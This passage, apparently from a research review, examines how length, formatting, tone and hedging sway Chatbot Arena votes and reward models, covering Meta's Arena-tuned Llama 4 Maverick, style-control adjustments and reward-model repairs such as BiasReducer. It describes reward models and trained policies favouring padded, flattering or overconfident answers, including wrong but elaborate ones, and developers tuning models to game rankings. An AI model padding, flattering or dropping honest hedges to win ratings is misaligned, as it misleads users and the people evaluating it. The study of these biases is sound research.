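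The Arena version was wordier than the public version in at least 97% of pairs. For each trait, the table shows how the two versions differed and how Arena voters chose in 2024 when one answer had more of the trait than the other. The differences use the same scale from −1 to 1, and a positive number means the Arena version had more of the trait.

| Trait | Voters who chose the answer with more of it | Arena version compared with public version |
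|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 58% | +0.97 |
| Bold and italic type | 57% | +0.96 |
| Enthusiasm | 59% | +0.95 |
| Personal pronouns | 49% | +0.94 |
| Compliments to the user | 57% | +0.92 |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 41% | −0.03 |
| Formal language | 53% | −0.37 |
| Concision | 40% | −0.75 |

Several rows look like the amplification in the formula, with voters' mild preferences becoming near-certainties in the Arena version. But voters did not favour personal pronouns, and they slightly favoured formal language, while the Arena version was much less formal than the public version. It also admitted uncertainty about as often as the public version, although voters tended to reject such answers. Training on similar votes could have produced some of these differences, and the pronouns may simply come with a chatty tone. Meta could also have written the personality into the model's instructions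 or training examples.

The public record doesn't settle how Meta trained the model. The Arena team's statement of 8 April 2025, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, describes the model as "customized" to "optimize for human preference" and criticises Meta for not making that clearer, but it doesn't specify the data, the reward or the method. The case is good evidence that Meta thought Arena voters liked long, excited and flattering answers, but weaker evidence of what training on votes does by itself.

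Findeis and colleagues also gave ten models from three companies the same 500 prompts and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. If voters' preference for length always outweighed other influences, each new model should be wordier than the last.

| Model | Verbosity | Bold and italic type | Compliments to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.09 | +0.11 | −0.02 |
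| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | +0.32 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.09 | +0.34 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.23 | +0.69 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.74 | +0.71 | +0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.38 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.59 | +0.68 | +0.03 |

GPT-5-Chat was somewhat wordier than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1-Chat was much terser and used far less formatting. GPT-5.3-Chat reversed only part of that change. Gemini's answers became shorter between versions 2.5 and 3, then grew longer again, and remained wordier than GPT-4o's throughout. Gemini also nearly stopped complimenting users on their questions. Later Claude models used more formatting than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their answers stayed close to GPT-4o's in length.

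These figures describe the models' default style, and all three companies have released newer models since. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ones for the traits in the table. The two disagreed more about how often models admitted limits or uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels showed little difference between GPT-4o and any of the ten models, while Claude Haiku 4.5's showed the three Gemini models doing this less than GPT-4o (−0.15 to −0.18) and GPT-5.3-Chat doing it more (+0.20). It is therefore unclear whether newer models express more or less uncertainty, though the changes in length are easy to see.

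*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' overuse of the emphatic correction, a figure of speech in which a writer rejects one description and replaces it with a stronger one. The paper names human raters as the most likely source but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares trained models with people and not with the same models before preference training. Marketing copy and motivational posts also use the figure heavily, so a model could have learned it from them before any rater saw its answers.

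## Adjusting votes and rankings for style

A company can climb a public ranking by training its model to write the long, heavily formatted answers that voters like, as Meta may have done with its Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick. Since 2024, several ranking sites have tried to correct for this without collecting new votes. They estimate how much each style feature they measure affects voters' choices, then calculate how the models would rank if their answers were the same on those features.

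### Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which here gives a strength to each model instead of a score to each answer. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, added four differences in style to the formula: length, headers, bold text and lists. With the changes described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the formula becomes

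P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

where a and b are the models' strengths, each z is the difference between the answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The differences are relative:

z = (amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

Comparing an answer of 40 tokens with one of 20 gives a value of 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS rescales these values so that the effects of different features can be compared. It then finds the model strengths and style effects that together best fit the votes, and the adjusted ranking sorts models by strength alone.

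Suppose model A is stronger than model B by 0.10, A's answer is one unit longer than B's on the rescaled measure, and the effect of length is 0.25. The total is 0.35, so A should win 58.7% of votes. If the answers were equally long, A would win 52.5%. Most of A's lead in votes therefore comes from length, and the adjusted ranking keeps only the part due to strength.

The real effect of length was 0.249, almost the same as in this example. Lists had an effect of 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019. Between otherwise equal models, an answer one unit longer would win 56.2% of votes, while an answer with one more unit of each kind of formatting would win only 51.8%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and some of the effect of length was attributed to them.

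Movva and colleagues found a much larger advantage for formatting on Arena, but they measured it differently and excluded prompts with one correct answer. LMSYS's formula also includes a separate strength term for each model, so the estimated effect of formatting isn't inflated just because better models use more of it.

The table shows where six models ranked before and after the adjustment. Models with similar scores can share a rank.

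| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 to 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 to 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 to 7 |

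The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it. Claude 3 Opus rose six places. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank didn't change with both adjustments.

### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the adjustment to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of each chatbot's responses on a five-step scale. A "very positive" response was enthusiastic and highly encouraging, while a "neutral" one was calm, factual and direct.

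| Feature | Effect, August 2024 | Effect, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |

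Voters favoured cheerful responses over calm, factual ones, but tone had a small effect compared with length. Emoji made almost no difference. Even so, the adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally.

The preference looks stronger in the unadjusted votes, where very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But that figure doesn't account for differences in length or in the models' ability. If stronger models also wrote more cheerfully, some of those wins would be due to their other advantages rather than their tone.

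Very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute this to users who asked the chatbot to insult them. For a request like "Roast me", a harsh tone is part of what the user wants, so it would be a mistake to treat it as only style.

### What Arena does now

Arena's main text ranking now appears to use style control by default. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks Arena's scores, labels the ranking of 28 October 2026 as style-controlled and the default view. Arena also publishes text, image, search and document rankings without style control.

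Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. Arena found this when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined the search ranking in August 2025, and it made the ranking without the style adjustment the default for search while it studied the difference.

The same method can correct for influences other than style. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt a user's conversation with a single model. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

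Small adjustments can matter because the leading models are so close. In Arena's (2026) text ranking for 22 November, the first and tenth models were 26 points apart. On the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the 2024 effect of length equals 43 points per unit. If that effect still held, an average length difference of 0.6 units would equal about 26 points, the gap between first and tenth place.

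### Other rankings that adjust for style

LMSYS had a precedent in work on AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between the two answers. They then used it to predict each model's win rate if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Unlike Arena's method, this one corrects for an LLM judge's preference for length rather than people's.

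The two also measure length differently. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses

tanh(difference in length / typical difference in length)

where tanh is a function that levels off as its input grows. A difference of twice the typical size gives 0.96 and one of four times gives 0.999, so further length hardly counts. But the formula treats 20 extra tokens the same whether they double a short answer or barely change a long one. Arena's measure would treat them very differently.

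Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI, started its own ranking in 2025. Users chat with a model of their choice and are sometimes offered a second answer from another model to compare. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adjusts for differences in length, formatting and loading time. It gives the direction of each effect and the resulting changes in rank, but not the coefficients, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared directly with Arena's.

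Longer answers won more often here too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures reflect differences in the models' ability as well as in length. Gemini models wrote the longest answers in the comparison. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, while Claude Opus 4, without extended reasoning, rose from sixth to third.

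Scale AI received answers from OpenAI's o3 through a programming interface, where the model often left out the formatting codes that the chat window displays as headings and bold text. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but with all three adjustments it remained ninth.

People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though it acknowledges that there could be other explanations. A model that reasons at length before answering may be slower and also give a better answer. When Scale AI adjusted only for loading time, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment partly penalized the model for giving better answers.

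### An economic model of the same votes

Style control gives every voter the same preferences. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft by an economist at the University of Toronto, lets preferences vary between people and between prompts. It uses Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In simplified form, the value of an answer to a voter is

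value = (taste for style × style of the answer) + (taste for ability × ability of the model) + other quality of the model + chance

Benchmark scores and similar measures represent ability. The style features include length, formatting, reading difficulty, sentiment and assertiveness. A voter picks the answer with the higher value, or rejects both if neither is good enough.

A language model labelled each answer as assertive ("This is the best approach"), tentative ("This might help") or neutral, meaning descriptive without much confidence or hesitation. In the most detailed version of the statistical model, the effect compared with neutral answers was −0.215 for tentative answers and −0.048 for assertive ones. For a voter with average tastes, these figures imply that a tentative answer would win 44.6% of votes against an otherwise identical neutral one. An assertive answer would win 48.8%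 against a neutral one and 54.2% against a tentative one.

Voters therefore penalised tentative answers but, on average, did not favour assertive wording over plain statements. Findeis and colleagues found that the more confident of two answers usually won on Arena, which is compatible with this result because their comparison had no separate neutral category. Voters disliked tentative answers on every topic Caoui examined. But the tentative label included "I don't know" and disclaimers as well as ordinary hedges, so the size of the penalty for "I think" alone is uncertain.

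Voters differed more about assertive wording. A single coefficient for confidence would show only that the average voter slightly prefers a neutral answer to an assertive one, but the estimated spread of tastes implies that about 45% of voters prefer the assertive answer.

The model also includes a measure of how often an answer uses words of three or more syllables. On average, these words had almost no effect on votes. They helped answers in maths and coding but counted against most answers that gave practical guidance. An answer about food safety would probably give practical guidance, so this is further evidence that long words would count against it.

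Length had a large average effect, 0.68 per standard deviation, but tastes varied so much that roughly one voter in four would prefer the shorter answer. The estimate also depends heavily on how tastes are modeled. When the model used the same tastes for every voter, the effect was only 0.09.

Caoui counts the tone and layout that users like as part of a model's value to them, rather than treating that preference as an error to remove. By this measure, the value people could get from the available chatbots rose by 38% between July 2024 and July 2025, assuming they chose the best model for each prompt. Better ability accounted for 61% of the gain and changes in style for 39%. Style's share was 44% for practical guidance and 29% for coding.

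Those shares depend on counting length as style. Caoui acknowledges that longer answers may be more complete and accurate, and describes a check that counts length as part of ability instead. But the appendix for that check is empty in the draft, so we don't know how much of the 39% would remain.

### When a longer answer is a better one

The main objection to style control is that length and structure may be part of what makes an answer good. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. If voters choose that answer for its explanation, adjusting for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

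Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions about food safety. A includes a useful warning, such as not to give honey to babies, in 80% of its answers, and B does so in 20%. The warning makes an answer one unit longer, and the answers are otherwise equal in quality and length. Voters don't care about length, but when only one answer has the warning, 70% of them choose that answer.

| Answers with the warning | Comparisons | Share A wins | Votes for A |
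|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 64 | 70% | 44.8 |
| Both or neither | 32 | 50% | 16.0 |
| Only B's | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 62% | 62.0 |

Model A wins 62% of the votes because its answers are more useful. The formula adjusts only for length, and in these data the longer answer wins 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. When the answers are the same length, the models win equally often. The formula therefore fits the votes perfectly with a length effect of 0.85 and no difference in strength between the models, so the adjusted ranking shows a tie.

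The votes would look the same if A had added padding and voters liked it. The tie would then be a fair result. We can't tell from votes and word counts alone which explanation is true.

The formula doesn't always underrate a better model that writes longer answers. If A were more accurate than B in both its short and long answers, it would win even when their answers had the same length, and the formula would count those wins as strength. As Caoui points out, a model loses credit unfairly when its longer answers are also its better ones. The formula could also give a model too much credit. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their longer answers will tend to be worse. The formula will then underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake, and a model that pads its answers will keep part of its advantage.

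### Style that the adjustment misses

Arena's adjustment can't remove the effect of features it doesn't measure, and its published features don't include metaphors, elevated vocabulary or hedges. If voters like imagery, a model that uses it often will appear stronger, even after the adjustment. If ornate answers are also longer, the adjustment will attribute some of imagery's effect to length and take too much credit away from long, plain answers. Similarly, when LMSYS left length out of the adjustment, some of length's effect was attributed to lists.

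Hedging could matter more for rankings. If Caoui's estimated effect for tentative answers held, a model that was always tentative would score about 37 points lower than an equally good one that was always neutral. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026, and adjusting for length and formatting wouldn't remove the penalty. Real models are tentative only some of the time, so they should lose fewer points. But a developer seeking a high rank would still have a reason to make a model hedge less, even if its answers became no more reliable.

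### The case for adjusting anyway

A defender of style control can reply that leaving votes unadjusted is also a choice. An unadjusted ranking rewards length even when the extra words add nothing useful, so a company can raise its model's score by making the model wordier. Adjusting for style weakens that incentive.

Adjusting for length also doesn't remove all the credit for good long answers, because a model still gets credit for winning more often than the length of its answers would predict. Suppose a model's answers are always one unit longer than a rival's and win 60% of votes. With a length effect of 0.249, an equally strong model with answers that long would win a predicted 56.2%. The remaining advantage counts as strength, so the model would still win a predicted 53.9% if the lengths were equal.

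LMSYS called its method a first step and warned that it could not rule out a link between length and quality. Publishing the rankings with and without the adjustment partly addresses this problem, because readers can see when a model's position depends on the adjustment. For example, Grok-2-mini's fall from sixth to eighteenth is good evidence that its original rank relied on long, formatted answers, but weaker evidence that the extra length didn't make those answers better.

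The unadjusted ranking is more useful for predicting which model's usual answers people will choose. The adjusted ranking is probably better for comparing ability, if most of the effect of length comes from wordiness rather than useful detail. To measure how much comes from wordiness, researchers would need to change the length of answers at random and check what else changed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

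## Changing the comparisons or the reward model

Adjusting a ranking for style leaves the reward model unchanged, so a policy trained on that model's scores still learns to pad its answers or drop its hedges. To prevent that, developers have to intervene earlier. They can change what they ask raters, add training pairs that penalise a style, or alter the reward model after it is trained.

### Asking raters different questions

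Some ratings may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue in their paper *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

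Only 65 of the 136 pairs had exactly the same prompt and answer, so the participant may have had a reason to change the score in the rest. The paper also reports that a typical PRISM participant was inconsistent in 56% of comparisons, but this figure appears to include different answers to the same prompt, and it is not inconsistent to prefer one answer to another.

Raters without a preference only pull the vote towards 50% if they choose at random, but they do more harm if they choose whatever stands out. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a settled view about the two honey answers and split evenly. The other 40 have no view, but 30 of them pick the golden frost answer because it is more striking. The ornate answer then wins 60% of the votes. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether style affects undecided raters this way. But one of their proposals, an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option that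 raters can use without penalty, would let developers leave those 40 votes out.

They also suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can identify people who answer at random, but not someone who always picks the more ornate answer, because that person's ratings would be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

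Another proposal is to have people rate qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. There is some evidence that this measures content more reliably. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters judged which of two texts responded better to the prompt and, separately, which was closer to an author's style. They agreed with each other more about content than about style.

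However, asking about factual errors separately doesn't stop style from influencing the answer. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers had been asked specifically about factual errors. Hosking and colleagues suspected that complex language might have a similar effect, because a writer who seems knowledgeable is more likely to be believed.

A rubric, or list of specific requirements, reduces the effect of style on the score. For the honey question, it might award one point each for saying that the honey is safe, explaining the crystals and suggesting warm water. The plain and ornate answers would both get three points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges marked answers using rubrics, and an answer's length did not raise its score.

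How much rubrics help human graders is less clear. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared people's rubric scores with their choices between outputs designed to differ in quality. By one estimate, about 66% of the advantage that people's choices had over chance was associated with length. But the better outputs also tended to be longer, so people may have been responding to quality. A rubric also requires someone to know in advance what a good answer contains, which is easier for a question about honey than for a request for a poem.

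### Adding pairs in which the style loses

Developers can also add their own comparisons to the training data without changing the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs to break the link between an answer having a certain feature and being preferred.

They started with pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to penalise. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, for example by inserting jargon, and the researchers kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature and trained the four existing reward models further on them. For lists and jargon, they also included 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the artificial pairs wouldn't dominate.

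Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% range for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
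| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The method clearly worked for jargon. The reward models now picked the version with more jargon in about 22% of pairs, close to the 20.9% for humans. The improvement for vagueness was even larger, but only when measured against the authors' judgements.

For length, the models picked the longer version less often, which brought them closer to the human rate. But they agreed with people hardly any more than before, because they often chose the short answer on different questions than people did. That may be impossible to fix with these pairs, because the raters disagreed so much with each other about length.

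Training against lists probably made the reward models worse. They had picked lists about as often as people did, so lowering that rate moved them away from human preferences. The same probably applies to agreement with the user, which the models already chose slightly less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these results overcorrection. A developer could avoid it by measuring human preferences first and adding training pairs only for features that the reward model chooses more often than people do.

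The reward model is likely to overcorrect, because the answer with the feature loses in every added pair. The same pattern appears in the curated data that may have taught newer reward models to penalise length. Each added pair also uses only one rewrite, so the model could learn to penalise other changes that GPT-4o tends to make when editing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The results were similar to those of the separate repairs, except that skew towards vagueness fell less, from about 61% to 38.5%. The combined repair lowered scores on RewardBench by about 0.9% on average, while the separate repairs left them almost unchanged. The reward models therefore kept most of their general accuracy, but the researchers didn't train a policy with them to see whether its writing improved.

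### Removing a direction from the reward model

One can also correct a reward model without further training. The model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, called activations. Its last layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the score. If hedging shifts the activations in a consistent direction, one can subtract that shift before the last layer computes the score.

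To find the direction, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, averaged those for direct answers to the same questions, and took the difference. They scaled this difference to a length of one to get a direction p. The correction is

new activations = h − α(p · h)p

where h is the original list of activations and p · h measures how far it points along p. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that component completely.

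This example uses two activations, though real models use thousands. Suppose hedged answers have average activations of (1, 5) and direct ones (4, 1). The difference is (−3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the score is the first activation plus half of the second.

| Answer | Activations | Score | Corrected activations | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
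| Correct and direct | (4, 1) | 4.50 | (3.04, 2.28) | 4.18 |
| Correct but hedged | (1, 5) | 3.50 | (3.04, 2.28) | 4.18 |
| Wrong and direct | (3, 2) | 4.00 | (2.88, 2.16) | 3.96 |

Before the correction, the wrong answer scores higher than the hedged correct one. Afterwards, both correct answers score higher than the wrong one. The two correct answers get the same score because, in this example, they differ only along the direction the correction removes.

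In real reward models, hedged and direct answers still got different scores after the correction. The remaining difference was useful because all five models tended to score the direct wording higher when they could pick out the correct answer and the hedged wording higher when they couldn't.

Removing everything along a direction can also discard useful information. When Fein and colleagues applied the method to their test with confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between a model's preferred label and its ability to pick the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. At 1.5 times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for every model. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each reward model.

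The length correction used padded and concise solutions to school maths problems. It reduced both the old DeBERTa model's preference for long answers and the newer models' penalty for them. On ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised padding in maths, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. So the method can correct a bias in either direction, which is an advantage over adding pairs in which the longer answer always loses.

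The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues describe these results as statistically no worse than the original, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The small measured loss is therefore better evidence than the test that the corrections preserved accuracy.

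The researchers also tested the length correction in best-of-n selection, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each prompt. On everyday prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the answers chosen after the correction won more length-controlled comparisons. The researchers derived a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from maths, which suggests that a developer may need a new direction for each kind of request.

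On maths problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct answers chosen rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length had evidently caused few of the wrong choices.

### Biases that one direction can't remove

Agreement with the user is harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward model could answer correctly and added a suggested answer to each. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to favour correct suggestions, or caused other losses.

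In the two-number example, the correction works because hedging and correctness shift the activations in different directions. If agreement and correctness shifted them in nearly the same direction, removing one would remove most of the other. That could easily happen in training, because users are often right, so good answers often agree with them.

Fein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with reward models' preferences for the writing of particular language models. A writing style involves many habits that vary with the prompt, and some may come with better content. Ornate prose may be closer to a whole style than to length, because it combines imagery, unusual words and sentence rhythm. If it is more like length, subtracting one direction might work.

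### Testing style against correctness

Testing a repair requires pairs of answers in which the more elaborate one is incorrect. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, includes such pairs by comparing correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. For example, a correct and an incorrect answer about honey could each have a short version, a long version, and a long version with headings and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons.

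| | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Same style | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, long | Easy | Same style | Hard |
| Correct, formatted | Easy | Easy | Same style |

In the three hard pairs, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one. A grader that always picks the more elaborate answer therefore gets these three wrong and all the easy ones right, while a grader that judges correctness gets all nine right.

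*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the hard pairs to test a method that selects corrections automatically. The method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and agreement with the user. For each feature, it learns a direction from ordinary answers and, in most cases, from rewrites that increase or reduce the feature. Then it changes the weights in the reward model's last layer so that the score depends less on that direction.

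This is closely related to subtracting the direction from the activations. In the two-number example, the score used weights of 1 and 0.5. Changing the weights to 0.88 and 0.66 gives the original activations the same new scores as in the table (4.18, 4.18 and 3.96).

BiasReducer makes each correction as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on a separate set of preference data by more than two percentage points. For new answers, it checks which features most affect the reward model's scores and applies up to four corrections, without needing to know which answers people preferred. In one test, using only 100 examples led to the same selection as using the full set 89% of the time.

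Liu and colleagues tested five reward models and compared the results with further training on extra preference pairs. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two training methods for comparison.

| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena votes for the shorter answer | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, a test of superficial features | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

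On the hard pairs from ordinary chat, accuracy rose from only 26% to 45%. Even after the repair, these reward models usually preferred a wrong answer with more style to a correct one with less.

Liu and colleagues built the Arena test from 1,000 real votes in which people chose the shorter of two answers. The longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These votes are valuable because the answers were unaltered and the voters had some reason to reject the longer one. The original reward models scored the voter's choice higher in only a third of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

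But a grader that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, and one that always picked the less elaborate answer would score 100% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. So neither test can distinguish a model that has stopped rewarding style from one that has started to penalise it. RM-Bench's easy pairs could show the difference, because the correct answer in those pairs is also the more elaborate one. A set of Arena votes in which people preferred the longer answer would do the same for length.

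BiasReducer can push a correction past the neutral point. In the two-number example, doubling the correction changes the weights to 0.76 and 0.82. The hedged correct answer then scores 4.86, the wrong one 3.92 and the direct correct one 3.86. The wrong answer outscores the direct correct one because the model now gives higher scores to activations that resemble hedging.

This may have happened with length. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, a single correction of neutral strength raised accuracy on the Arena test by 21.5 points, while the strength selected by BiasReducer raised it by 31.4. The limit on lost accuracy provides some protection, but it applies to the average across all kinds of pairs. A large loss on pairs where the longer answer is better could go unnoticed if the model improved on other pairs.

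Liu and colleagues got better evidence by training two small language models on scores from the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of these three sets of answers at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 318 words after training with the original reward model and 291 with the edited one, and their quality was about the same. The edit prevented most of the growth in length without any sign of lower quality. However, all the ratings came from one LLM judge, and RM-Mistral-7B was the reward model that BiasReducer had improved most.

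### Correcting a preference in plain language

In all of these repairs, a developer first decides which features should matter less. The method in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) instead lets the person who made the choices decide which features matter. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option in a set of examples, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named preferences, such as a liking for emotional depth in films. The method links each preference to a direction in a numerical representation of the options. After a person chooses, it shows what it would infer from the choice, and the person can accept, remove or change each inference.

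Someone who picked the golden frost answer could then explain that they liked the instructions and not the imagery.

In a test of the method, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. The named preferences predicted people's other choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They did about as well as a standard statistical method, or better, which means that much of the gain over random directions doesn't depend on the names.

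Corrections improved accuracy less. Letting people accept or remove inferences added a further 4.5 points for dilemmas, while the 0.7-point drop for films was indistinguishable from no effect. Letting them choose from five levels of liking added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices.

For films, people clearly preferred summaries of their tastes based on the inferences they had accepted and removed, even though these corrections hadn't made predictions more accurate. So a person's approval of a description is weak evidence that it explains their choices. Someone might sincerely delete "likes ornate language" from a profile and still choose ornate answers.

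Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot answers, but did not ask people to correct anything. The named preferences included conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance. Together they captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for films and 15% for dilemmas, and they overlapped more. Chatbot answers may differ in too many ways for a short list to cover, so the results for films may not apply to them.

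### Ornate prose in fiction

None of these repairs targets imagery or elevated vocabulary. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B may reward refined wording, but refined wording isn't one of the seven features BiasReducer can correct. The closest attempt is the reward model trained on professional writers' edits, which cut purple prose but also made many other changes that the model learned from at the same time.

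It is harder to tell when a correction has gone too far in fiction, because stories have no correct answer to check against. Fein and colleagues could tell that newer reward models over-penalised length because the models ranked wrong solutions above padded correct ones. A reward model that ranks a spare ghost story above an atmospheric one may be overcorrecting, or the spare story may be better. Rewriting also helps less with fiction, since removing a story's imagery can remove part of what the reader asked for.

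If a developer added comparisons in which the ornate version always lost, the reward model would probably learn to penalize good description as well as empty decoration, even though lay readers mildly prefer vivid imagery in fiction. Subtracting a single direction for ornament would have a similar problem, because it would correct a food safety answer and a ghost story in the same way. A method that chooses corrections for each kind of request, as BiasReducer does, could in principle correct for ornament in factual answers but not in fiction.

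Another option is to base the reward on rubrics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training a small language model, Qwen 3 4B, to write stories this way. In 500 comparisons, human experts preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and its longer stories were no more likely to win than its shorter ones. This is good evidence that training with rubrics can improve stories without relying on length. But checking length can't show whether the stories became more ornate, or whether the experts liked them for that reason.

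To correct for ornament in fiction, a developer would need some comparison pairs in which cutting an image improves the passage and others in which adding one does. Professional writers could supply both kinds, since they both cut and added description when they edited AI paragraphs.
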